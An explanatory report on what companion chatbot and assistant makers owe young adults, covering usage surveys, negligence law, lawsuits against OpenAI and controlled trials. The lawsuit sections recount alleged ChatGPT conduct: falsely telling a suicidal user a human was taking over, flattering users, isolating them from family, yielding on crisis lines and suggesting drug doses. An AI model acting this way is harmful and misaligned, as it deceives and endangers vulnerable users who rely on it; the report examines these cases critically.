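# Duties of care for conversational AI aimed at young adults

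## What are these chatbots, how are they marketed to young adults, and what is a duty of care?

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that people use for an ongoing social, emotional or romantic relationship. It answers speech or text in the voice of a friend, partner, mentor or fictional character, at any hour and for as long as the user likes. Companies first offered these chatbots as separate apps and later built them into social media. Many people now find similar company in general assistants such as ChatGPT, which companies sell for a wide range of tasks. Legislators and regulators have concentrated on the risks to children, and most of the safeguards they have written end at 18. It is much less settled what the makers owe to late adolescents (16 and 17), who are legally minors in most countries, and to young adults (18 to 25).

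### Companion apps, companion features and general assistants

Companion apps are designed to give users a relationship with a chatbot. On Character.AI, people talk to characters that other users have written, while Replika gives each user a single companion to shape. (Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, but *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), a policy paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicts that its technology will still be used under licence.) According to *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and wellbeing, about half of Replika's users report a romantic relationship with the avatar they created, and users of AI companions spend nearly four times as long with them as other people spend with chatbots such as ChatGPT.

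Companion features are built into apps that people already have for other reasons. Snapchat put a chatbot named My AI into its users' chat lists in 2023. Meta has offered AI characters on Instagram and Messenger, and in July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added animated companions to its Grok app, including a flirtatious anime figure named Ani. Someone who would never look for an "AI girlfriend" can come across one of these next to messages from real friends.

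Some people use general assistants as companions. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of American adults online have social or emotional interactions with AI. Elon University named the assistants as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. The survey's definition was broad enough to include role-play, but 31% of these users considered their chatbot a friend, and 39% had told it things they would not tell other people.

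The boundaries between these products are not clear, and researchers often ignore them. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families, defined AI companions in a 2025 survey as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want." Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) pointed out that this definition covers ChatGPT as well as Replika. The difference still matters for a legal duty because it bears on what a company invited people to do. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of American adults, describes Replika as explicitly marketed for mental-health support, whereas people bring their troubles to ChatGPT although OpenAI did not design it for counselling. OpenAI can fairly argue that it never promised comfort, but it would have a harder time arguing that it could not foresee people seeking it.

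### How software keeps up a character

All of these products use a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. In the usual design, the model stores nothing between messages. The chatbot seems like a lasting person largely because the company's software gives the model additional material every time the user writes.

A chatbot might play an invented character called Mara, a sardonic art student. Her persona prompt is a page of instructions, often hidden from the user, that sets out her name, her history, her way of talking, her relationship to the user and the subjects she avoids. When the user returns after two days and types "I'm back", the software assembles a much longer text. It starts with the persona prompt and adds notes from stored memory, a database of details from earlier conversations, such as that the user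 failed a chemistry exam in May and has a sister named Jo. It then adds the most recent stretch of conversation and finally the new message. The model generates a plausible continuation of this text, perhaps a joke about chemistry and a question about Jo. The software saves any new detail that seems worth keeping and repeats the process with the next message.

If the company deleted the stored notes, Mara would treat the user as a stranger. Rewriting the persona prompt could make Mara suddenly cold or affectionate, even with the same notes. Companies also train the model itself to be warm or playful, but the prompt is the easiest part to change.

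On Character.AI, users do much of the character writing themselves. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people in one of the service's community channels, counted 2,110 members under 18, of whom 59% reported that they had created at least one character. When a teenager writes a character, the company still supplies the model, memory and filters, so any account of who is responsible for what the character says has to address both roles.

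General assistants use the same underlying technology. One example is ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced in August 2026. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a research arm of Common Sense Media, explains that it is a set of settings, prompts, interface features and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories, such as signs of self-harm), not a separate app or model. OpenAI turns these on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. It could therefore turn them on for a 19-year-old without building anything new. Whether it should, and whether it can tell who is 19, are separate questions.

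### How companies reach young adults

The most reliable figures on users' ages are for ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and Harvard working with the National Bureau of Economic Research, analysed consumer use up to July 2025. Gizmodo reported that users aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages in the study. This is a share of adult messages only, because the study excluded users under 18, and it relies on self-reported ages. But the sample was large, with 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study.

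The 46% figure shows that the most popular assistant has a young audience, but it doesn't measure companionship. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of all use, but Chatterji and colleagues found that most conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing, and that self-expression made up a relatively small share. Even a small share is a lot of people, because more than a billion people use ChatGPT every week by OpenAI's count of September 2026.

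Evidence on the companion apps is patchier. Among members of the Character.AI channel who disclosed an age, 50% said they were 13 to 17 and 16.8% said they were 18 or over, while others wrote only "teen" or "minor". People who join a fan channel and volunteer their age are not a representative sample of the service's users. Chinese studies of adults also had young samples. *Loneliness to consumption intention* covered 393 people who used companion apps at least twice a week, and 79% of them were 18 to 27. Two thirds had paid for something in the app, and almost half said their main purpose was emotional comfort or relief from loneliness. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* covered 666 adults recruited through companion-app communities on Chinese social media, of whom 42% (283) were 18 to 25. Online recruitment favours young people, which probably inflates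 the share of young adults in both studies.

TechRound, a British trade site, says companies market companion apps as digital friends, often with a personality the user chooses. Companies promote assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini to students as study help instead. In April 2025, OpenAI made the paid version of ChatGPT free to college students in the United States and Canada until the end of May, in time for final exams, and Google offered American students its paid Gemini plan free until the end of the next academic year. The same year, California State University agreed to provide a campus edition of ChatGPT to more than 460,000 students. These offers put an assistant into daily use at an age when many people have just left home, and a student can move from a lab report to a breakup in the same window.

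Companies also work to bring existing users back. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, leaked documents showed that Meta was training chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention". None of this proves that companion apps aim their advertising specifically at people aged 18 to 25. Surveys clearly show that the apps have a young audience, but the idea that companies deliberately recruit it is mostly an inference.

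### How many young adults use a chatbot for company

Estimates run from 7% to 80%, and much of the gap probably comes from what the surveys asked.

In the newest large survey, from November 2026, the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% said they had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). That age range includes late adolescents and only the younger half of young adults. *Me, myself and AI* (2025), by the British research institute Autonomy, is a closer match because it covers people aged 18 to 24 in the United Kingdom. Four in five had interacted with an AI companion at some point, and about two in five were regular users. Only one in four said they trusted their companion "completely" or "quite a bit".

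American figures are far lower. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and published the results by age in *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Of those aged 18 to 29, 7% said they ever used chatbots for companionship and 20% for emotional support or advice, compared with 2% and 4% of those aged 50 to 64. *Secret Soulmates*, a report from the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University, found that 15% of young adults who were dating, engaged or married regularly interacted with a chatbot that simulates a committed romantic partner. That is about double Pew's figure for companionship of any kind, even though everyone in this group already had a human partner.

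National differences explain some of this, since Gallup found the least interest in AI in the United States, Canada and Britain, but they cannot explain why Autonomy's British figure is the highest of all. Having once tried a chatbot with a personality is a much lower bar than saying one uses a chatbot "for companionship", a label some people may be reluctant to apply to themselves. Pew's 20% is arguably the more useful number for a duty of care, because a person who confides in a chatbot during a bad week depends on how it responds, whether or not they would call it a companion.

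### What a duty of care is

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to particular people. It does not require a company to prevent every injury. It can come from court decisions, a statute or, less securely, a company's own promises.

In English-speaking countries, judges have developed the law of negligence case by case. A person who sues for negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a café owner mops the floor at noon, the busiest hour, without putting out a warning sign, and a customer slips and breaks her wrist. The owner owed customers reasonable care (duty), and leaving the wet floor unmarked fell short of it (breach). The customer would not have fallen if the floor had been dry or marked, and a fall is the kind of accident one would expect (causation). The broken wrist is the damage. The claim fails if any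 element is missing. If the customer had skidded but kept her balance, the owner would have been just as careless but would owe her nothing, because she suffered no damage. If she had fainted and would have fallen anyway, the wet floor would not have caused the injury.

Several of these elements are harder to prove with chatbots. A conversation involves no physical hazard such as a wet floor, other events in a person's life could also have caused the harm, and courts have traditionally been more cautious about purely emotional harm than about physical injury. Much of the harm that worries researchers about companion chatbots, such as a user's gradual withdrawal from friends, is emotional.

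A legislature can settle some of this in advance by passing a statute that says a duty exists, lists the precautions and names the people it protects. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to pass such a statute for chatbots, with safety evaluations and public reporting of the results. At the end of November 2026, the group noted that no federal law specifically required chatbot companies to test for or guard against harms to children, though some states had their own rules. Its proposal would require companies to prevent and mitigate reasonably foreseeable harms "to minors", so it would not protect a 19-year-old using the same chatbot.

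That leaves the companies' promises, in usage policies, safety pages and published standards for model behaviour. A company can usually withdraw these when they become inconvenient. Americans for Responsible Innovation cite a finding that large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Promises can still have some legal force. Consumer-protection law in many countries prohibits misleading claims about a product, and under American negligence law someone who volunteers to protect another person may be liable for doing so carelessly.

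### What changes at 18

When users turn 18, they lose most of the statutory protection written for young people online and much of the voluntary protection. ChatGPT for Teens, for example, is for ages 13 to 17. Under OpenAI's rules for that group, the model should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings, and a parent with a linked account can receive an alert in some high-risk situations. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that several of these safeguards often failed in testing, so users may lose less protection in practice than on paper. But the rules still give outsiders a standard for measuring the company, though only in its treatment of minors. Negligence law, however, has no cut-off at 18, although a court may expect an adult to take more responsibility for the risks.

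Although any birthday would be an arbitrary cutoff, there are good reasons to use this one. Adults can sign contracts and keep their private lives from their parents, and a company that treated every 20-year-old as a child would take away freedoms the law has just granted them.

Neither the use of chatbots for emotional support nor the need for that support drops at age 18. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a national survey that also included young adults, found that 19.2% of respondents had at some time asked a chatbot for mental-health advice. The share was highest, at 24.1%, among those aged 18 to 21. People aged 19 to 29 were the loneliest age group in a 142-country survey that Meta and Gallup published in 2023, according to Space Daily's *A survey across 142 countries* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional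 Support, Survey Shows* (2026) reported that about 28% of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland met the threshold for a suspected anxiety disorder in early 2026, and that more than three in five of those who used AI described it as a "life adviser" or a "confidant". That survey does not separate 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds, and none of these studies shows that chatbots cause the distress.

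In the American survey, 63.3% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice had told nobody about it.

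## What harms have been reported among young adults, and how far can the reports be trusted?

When someone tells only a chatbot about a crisis, the chat log may be the only record of it. Much of what the public knows about serious harm to young adults comes from logs that users or bereaved parents gave to lawyers. Four lawsuits against OpenAI are especially relevant to this age group. They concern ChatGPT, a general assistant, and in particular GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024. The best-known lawsuits over a companion app, Character.AI, involve younger teenagers. The accounts below are the plaintiffs' allegations, not court findings.

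### Zane Shamblin

Zane Shamblin began using ChatGPT in October 2023 for his computer science coursework at Texas A&M University. According to The Lanier Law Firm's *Shamblin v. OpenAI Amended Complaint* (2026), the chatbot was impersonal at first. When he asked it that November how it was doing, it replied that it was "just a computer program" and had no feelings. In January 2024 he mentioned that he overthought things and kept putting off finding a therapist, and ChatGPT encouraged him to see one.

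By the end of 2024, ChatGPT's replies to Shamblin were full of slang and deliberate misspellings, and it was storing details about him for later conversations. His parents' lawyers blame OpenAI's design for the new tone. But Shamblin also wrote to it in slang, so the model may partly have been copying him. That winter he became anxious and depressed. He stopped cooking and going to the gym, and in December a doctor prescribed antidepressants. He finished a master's degree in May 2025 but hid from his family that he was not applying for jobs. In July he told ChatGPT that he used AI apps every day from late morning until 3 a.m.

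On June 2, 2025, he told ChatGPT that he had thought about suicide every day for about two months. The conversation lasted almost four hours and, by the lawyers' count, included two mentions of a suicide hotline. Two days later he stopped answering his parents' calls. On his mother's birthday he wrote that he felt guilty for not texting her, and ChatGPT replied, "you don't owe anyone your presence just because a calendar said 'birthday'". When he didn't answer a call from his father, ChatGPT called this a "power move". It did offer once, in early July, to help him write a short message to his siblings.

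In that July conversation, ChatGPT also sent a safeguard message, which read "i'm letting a human take over from here" and promised help from someone trained. Shamblin asked whether it could really do that. ChatGPT answered that it could not, and that the message popped up automatically when a conversation got heavy.

On the night of July 24 he told ChatGPT that he intended to end his life, and they exchanged messages for more than four hours. His parents allege that ChatGPT praised his farewell note, told him that missing his brother's graduation "ain't failure", and wrote "i love you" five times. The lawyers count one mention of the hotline that night. Towards the end, ChatGPT falsely promised a human helper five more times. He died soon after the last message, aged 23.

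When his parents sued in November 2025, OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. It added that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations and guide people towards real-world support.

### Alice Carrier

Alice Carrier was a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. In high school, doctors had diagnosed her with borderline personality disorder, a condition that involves intense, unstable emotions and a raised risk of suicide. Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) dates her first use of ChatGPT to November 2023, when she asked about computer hardware and games consoles. By March 2024 she was writing to it about loneliness, a breakup and her gender identity.

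That month she asked how to deal with suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT suggested that she talk to a trusted person, call a helpline, try therapy and make a safety plan. Her mother's lawyers call this reply appropriate and accept that ChatGPT's replies stayed appropriate for the rest of 2024. In January 2025, after another breakup, she wrote that she wanted to hurt herself, and ChatGPT still encouraged her to turn to other people.

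They allege that this changed within weeks. ChatGPT analysed the behaviour of Carrier's girlfriend, offered to draft messages to her and repeatedly told Carrier it was there for her. In June, when Carrier wrote that she was considering ways to kill herself, it offered to be the person who would "sit in the darkness" with her.

Early on July 1, after an argument with her partner, Carrier told ChatGPT that she had wanted to attempt suicide the day before. It suggested a crisis line. She answered that they only hang up on people or send the police. ChatGPT agreed that calling one could "feel downright dangerous" and wrote, "So I'm not going to push that. Not tonight." Elsewhere it wrote, "I won't help you die." That evening, when she again said she wanted to attempt suicide, it gave her a crisis number and told her to reach out to someone, but ended its replies by inviting her to keep talking.

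In their final exchange, on the afternoon of July 2, ChatGPT criticised Carrier's partner and hinted that she was seeing someone else. The partner was with her family. The lawyers found nowhere in this exchange that ChatGPT suggested Carrier contact another person. A friend had set out to visit Carrier but found her own bus pass had expired, and Carrier told her not to come. Carrier died that night.

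In *OpenAI sued by mother of Montréal woman who died by suicide* (2026), BetaKit said it had asked OpenAI for comment, but it printed no reply.

### Darian DeCruise

Darian DeCruise, a student at Morehouse College in Georgia, survived and brought his own case in January 2026. According to *Lawsuit*, an article Ars Technica published the following month, he began using ChatGPT in 2023 for athletic coaching, daily passages of scripture and help with past trauma. He alleges that in April 2025 ChatGPT began telling him that he was "meant for greatness" and would come closer to God by following numbered steps it had devised. The steps involved cutting himself off from everyone and everything except ChatGPT.

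The OECD's *Student Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Triggers Psychosis* (2026) reports that DeCruise came to believe he was a prophet, spent time in hospital and received a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, an illness with episodes of depression and of mania, or abnormally high mood. The only safeguard at issue is advice to get medical help, which he says ChatGPT never gave him.

Creative Collaboration's *'AI injury attorneys' sue ChatGPT in another AI psychosis case* (2026) reports the claim by DeCruise's side that he had no history of mania. Even if that is true, he may have been becoming ill already and drawn the chatbot into his beliefs. Bipolar disorder often first appears in the late teens or early twenties, and a sense of divine mission is a common symptom of mania. ChatGPT could still have made the episode worse by agreeing with him. The full log, with dates, would help to show which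 of them introduced the idea of a divine mission.

Ars Technica quoted an OpenAI statement about improving how its models "recognize and respond to signs of mental and emotional distress". OpenAI wrote the statement in August 2025, five months before DeCruise sued, so it was not a response to his allegations.

### Sam Nelson

Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott sued OpenAI in May 2026 over the death of their 19-year-old son, Sam Nelson. He had been using ChatGPT to get information about drugs, according to CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that he began using it in 2023, when he was in high school, for help with homework and computer problems. When his mother questioned its reliability, he told her it had access to "everything on the Internet" and so "had to be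 right", according to Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026).

When he first asked about taking drugs safely, ChatGPT refused and warned him of the consequences. Dataconomy's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT advice allegedly led to son's overdose* (2026) reports that his parents allege it began giving specific guidance after OpenAI launched GPT-4o. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports the family's claim that, on the day of the overdose, ChatGPT "actively recommended" combining Xanax, a prescription sedative, with kratom, a plant-based drug sold as a supplement.

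Gizmodo reported that ChatGPT had still warned him that mixing Xanax with other sedatives or opioids could be dangerous, but that it had also suggested doses and never urged him to get medical help. His mother found him dead the next day. The toxicology report indicated that a mixture of alcohol, Xanax and kratom had stopped his breathing. His mother told reporters that nothing in the system had flagged his conversations, according to Deseret News (2026).

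OpenAI called it "a heartbreaking situation" and said that its thoughts were with the family.

### What recurs and what differs

All four began using ChatGPT in 2023 to ask practical questions, not to find a companion, but three gradually came to use it as a confidant. Asking new users whether they want emotional support would therefore not have identified any of them. Nelson seems to have treated ChatGPT more as an authority than as a friend, and the main allegation in his case is that it gave him dangerous medical advice. A system that checked only for suicidal language might not have flagged his conversations.

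The Shamblin, Carrier and DeCruise cases all allege that ChatGPT isolated users from other people. It allegedly made excuses for Shamblin's silence towards his family, turned Carrier against her partner and told DeCruise to withdraw from everyone. The effect is hard to measure, since depression also makes people withdraw and someone in a failing relationship may have good reason to listen to criticism of a partner. The Shamblin log offers more specific evidence, because he said he felt guilty about ignoring his mother and ChatGPT's reply weakened that motive for contacting her.

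The four had different mental health histories. Carrier had a longstanding diagnosis. Shamblin told his parents in August 2023, two months before he first used ChatGPT, that he had once considered suicide in high school. He was taking antidepressants when he died. DeCruise had past trauma but, he says, no mania. The press accounts of Nelson's case describe drug use but don't mention a psychiatric illness.

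The chatbot gave both Shamblin and Carrier crisis referrals, meaning directions to a hotline, a professional or a trusted person. For Shamblin these were rare over many hours, and part of what he was told falsely suggested that a human was coming. Carrier got good referrals for about a year, but when she objected to crisis lines the chatbot gave way. Her objection had some basis, since some people do have bad experiences with them. A counsellor might have accepted it and asked about a friend, a doctor or a different service, but by her lawyers' account ChatGPT mostly offered itself. Its handling of Carrier would have passed a test that checks whether a hotline number appears in the first reply.

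### How lawyers select and tell these stories

A legal complaint argues for one side, and the lawyers who write it choose which messages to quote and interpret them all in their client's favor. Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel open the Carrier complaint by stating that OpenAI's safety systems never intervened, although they later describe the crisis number that ChatGPT gave her the night before she died. They also quote ChatGPT's refusal to help her die, which they describe as a lie.

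Their chronology also has a weak point. They attribute a change in the chatbot's tone to an especially sycophantic GPT-4o update in late April 2025, which flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and cite a message of April 21 as an example. OpenAI says it released that update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update therefore cannot explain the message, though an earlier change to the model may.

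OpenAI's account of a case can differ considerably from the family's. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, filed the first of these suits against the company. In its formal answer, OpenAI argued that their complaint quoted his chats selectively and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI is no more neutral than the families, and even if its count is right, only the complete logs can show what came between the referrals.

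Lawyers also decide which stories become lawsuits. In February 2026 a judge placed twelve cases under shared management (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). Two law groups had brought seven of the first eight, and one of them helped prepare the eighth. Both groups had been looking for such claims and wrote that they were investigating dozens more. The firm behind DeCruise's case calls itself "AI injury attorneys". Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three further suits in October. The number of cases may be rising because harm is increasing, but it may also be rising because more families have heard of the earlier cases and know whom to call.

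The first eight cases all allege harm from GPT-4o in or after April 2025. A change in the product could explain this pattern. A simpler possible explanation is that lawyers who had built a case around one model looked for clients who had used it. The plaintiffs also disagree about when the change came. Shamblin's parents place it in late 2024, Carrier's mother in early 2025, and Nelson's parents at the launch of GPT-4o.

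These lawsuits also give little reason to think that young adults are more at risk than other people. Of those first eight users, only Shamblin was aged 18 to 25. Two were late adolescents, and the others were older, including two men of 48. The lawyers' petition gives the age of one of the older men, Joshua Enneking, as 32 in one place and 26 in another. Its summaries plainly follow a template. They attribute every user's harm in part to "AI-related delusional disorder", including Shamblin's, although the complaint describes depression and withdrawal in his last months, without delusions.

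The complaints are therefore poor evidence of how often harm occurs, but better evidence of what ChatGPT can write. OpenAI could expose any invented messages by producing its own copies, so the quotations are probably accurate, though possibly incomplete. If so, ChatGPT told a suicidal man that help was on its way when it was not, which is a defect whether or not it caused his death.

Other cases never come to light. Shamblin's mother had never used ChatGPT and looked for his chats only because his roommate suggested it. The police had his phone, so she got into his college email and reset his ChatGPT password. Parents usually have no automatic access to a young adult's ChatGPT account, and a coroner may have no reason to ask for it. Lawsuits can therefore miss cases in which the chatbot affected the outcome, as well as include some in which it made no difference.

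### Doctors' reports and incident databases

Clinicians can better judge whether someone was already ill. In 2025 the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old woman, just above the age range of young adults, who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania, and her doctors could read the chat logs. But she had depression, anxiety and an attention disorder, took a prescription stimulant and had gone about a day and a half without sleep. She recovered with treatment. The delusions returned some months later, after she had stopped taking her antipsychotic medicine, resumed using the chatbot and again slept badly.

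Her symptoms returned after she went back to the chatbot, but she was also short of sleep and not taking her medicine. Both are well-known triggers of psychosis, and one patient's history cannot separate their effects from the chatbot's. The case is still a plausible account of how a chatbot could contribute, by agreeing with someone whose judgement was already failing.

Case reports also lack a denominator, the number of people among whom the cases arose. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, said in August 2025 that he had seen 12 people in hospital that year after they lost touch with reality in connection with AI. Most were men between 18 and 45. We can't tell whether 12 is a lot without knowing how many of his other patients used chatbots just as heavily. His count may also be higher than most psychiatrists' because many people in San Francisco work with AI, and a psychiatrist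 who becomes known for such cases will be sent more of them.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues in Denmark searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose notes suggested harm from chatbot use, such as stronger delusions. That is fewer than one in a thousand, but it is probably an undercount because doctors rarely asked about chatbots. The records also cover only people who were already in psychiatric care, so they cannot show how often chatbots make healthy people ill.

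Incident databases collect reports in one place but do not make them more reliable. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that draws on news articles. Its entry on DeCruise is labelled "AI generated", as is the explanation of why the case counts as an incident. The entry relies on a press report of a complaint, which gives one man's account as told by his lawyers. The entry gives no indication that anyone interviewed his doctors.

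Mistakes can spread along such a chain. Reporters working from the same lawsuit can disagree even on a simple fact. Deseret News described Nelson as a freshman and Engadget described him as a junior, although the difference hardly matters to his case. A database of this kind also counts only the harms that newspapers choose to report, so it will include a death linked to ChatGPT, which is news in several countries, but not a 20-year-old who slowly stops seeing friends.

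### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI can estimate how common signs of a crisis are among its users because it can examine conversations across its whole service. On October 27, 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which OpenAI discusses as emotional reliance. The three groups may overlap, so adding the percentages would not give a reliable total.

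ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the suicide category included about 1.2 million people. It now has more than a billion. If the old rates still hold, a billion weekly users would include 1.5 million people in the suicide category (0.15%) and 700,000 in the category for psychosis or mania (0.07%). These figures are illustrations, not new measurements, because OpenAI has since changed its models and the people using them have probably changed too.

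OpenAI got its percentages by using automated classifiers to look for worrying conversations, which it had described with help from mental-health clinicians. It warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the result considerably. If a classifier wrongly flagged just 0.1% of users who were in no danger, about two thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms. A classifier might mistake a novelist's dialogue or a question about a friend for a sign of danger. It can also miss people who hint at their intentions or never mention them, which would make the estimate too low. OpenAI did not publish error rates that would let outsiders work out which problem is larger.

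The figures are not broken down by age. Chatterji and colleagues found that people aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the adult messages in their sample, so many of the people flagged are probably young adults. But it would be wrong to estimate their number as 46% of 1.5 million, because heavy users send a disproportionate share of messages and rates of distress differ by age.

A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The annual total would be 1.5 million if the same people were flagged every week and 78 million if different people were flagged each time, so the actual number is somewhere in between.

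### Harm that a chatbot causes and distress that people bring to it

A natural baseline is how common suicidal thoughts are in the general population. The US government asks about them every year in the National Survey on Drug Use and Health. In 2023, about 12% of people aged 18 to 25 reported having seriously thought about suicide in the previous 12 months, compared with 5% of all adults. About 1.4% of all adults had made a plan.

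OpenAI's 0.15% is far below the survey's 12%, but the gap is not in itself reassuring because the figures measure different things. The survey covers thoughts that young Americans had over a year, while OpenAI's figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent in a single week among users of all ages around the world. Survey respondents were also asked about their thoughts, whereas a classifier can detect only what users choose to type.

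A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how the two figures could be consistent. If the 12% each have serious thoughts of suicide in four weeks of the year, then about 0.9% of young adults (12% × 4/52) have them in an average week. If one in six of those wrote about it to ChatGPT explicitly enough for a classifier to detect, the result would be about 0.15%. So OpenAI's estimate is about what one might expect from a very popular product when many people are suicidal, even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone.

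The total is equally consistent with a great deal of harm. If ChatGPT had caused or worsened the crisis for one in twenty of the people flagged, that would be 75,000 people a week, and the total would be the same. ChatGPT could also be preventing some crises, which would lower the total without anyone noticing.

It is also hard to tell how many deaths chatbots contributed to. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide, according to the World Health Organization. At that rate, there would be about 90,000 suicides a year among a billion ChatGPT users even if the chatbot had no effect. The few dozen lawsuits could be the only cases in which a chatbot played a part, or a small sample of many more.

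Separating the two requires comparing either people who use chatbots with similar people who do not, as in the controlled studies, or different versions of the same chatbot. OpenAI's withdrawn update of April 2025 allows the second comparison, because for a few days a great many people used a more flattering model than they had the week before. If the share of worrying conversations rose with the update and fell after OpenAI withdrew it, that would be much stronger evidence than any number of complaints. OpenAI has the logs to check this and could break the results down by age.

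## Do companion chatbots help or harm young adults, and which design features matter?

Researchers can separate a chatbot's effects from the distress people bring to it by randomly assigning them to use the chatbot or do something else. These trials suggest that companion chatbots briefly improve mood but, on average, change loneliness or mental health very little over a few weeks. Chatbots built to deliver therapy have done better. Few of the trials focused on young adults, and all were too small and too short to detect rare but severe harm.

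### Loneliness

The most encouraging results for companion chatbots come from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues. They asked people how lonely they felt before and after talking to a chatbot, and people felt less lonely afterward. One of their studies repeated this for seven days and included a control group. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), loneliness fell more after these conversations than after watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based AI assistant, and about as much as after talking to a human stranger.

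A trial at the University of British Columbia tested whether this relief lasts among 296 first-semester students. Each student spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a chatbot or writing short journal entries (Li, 2025, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*). The chatbot, Sam, ran on an OpenAI model instructed to be a warm and attentive friend. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person and by about 2% among those who texted Sam, which was no better than journaling.

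Sam did improve the students' mood. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after journaling, and that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. This is compatible with the earlier results, because De Freitas and his colleagues measured loneliness immediately before and after a conversation, whereas the Canadian team measured it again on day 15. A conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening but have no effect on it two weeks later.

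The comparison somewhat favoured the human partners. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, points out that the student pairs met briefly in person before they started texting. A third of the students in that group exchanged contact details at the end of the two weeks, so they may also have gained a friend. Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, and the result may not hold for someone who has nobody to text. The trial suggests that a student loses something by texting a chatbot instead of a classmate, but it gives no evidence that Sam made anyone lonelier.

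### Four weeks of daily use

Two larger trials followed adults for four weeks, mainly to compare kinds of chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults with an average age of 39.9 to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. It measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

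In March 2025 the team reported small differences between these groups, such as less emotional dependence with voice than with text. In what appears to be a later version of the paper, Fang and colleagues found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. But people who chose to use ChatGPT more were still lonelier at the end, had less contact with others and depended on it more. In the March analysis, the regression coefficients for daily time were small, at 0.03 for loneliness on a four-point scale and 0.10 for emotional dependence on a five-point scale.

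The trial did not assign these people to heavy use, so some may have used ChatGPT more because they were having a bad month. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT at all helped or harmed them.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled the chatbot's personality much more precisely. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity, to control "relationship-seeking" behaviour such as humour, simulated emotion and the chatbot's talk about itself. The vector made the chatbot warmer when added and colder when subtracted. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults, matched to the census by age, gender and race, talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday.

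After a month, people with the warm versions were no better or worse off than people with the cold ones. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. The difference in social health was 0.04, also indistinguishable from zero.

The warm versions did make people more attached. Sadness at the end of a week's conversations was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale, and interest in seeking AI companionship was almost 6 points higher. But the novelty wore off. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between "wanting" and "liking", which psychologists also see in addiction.

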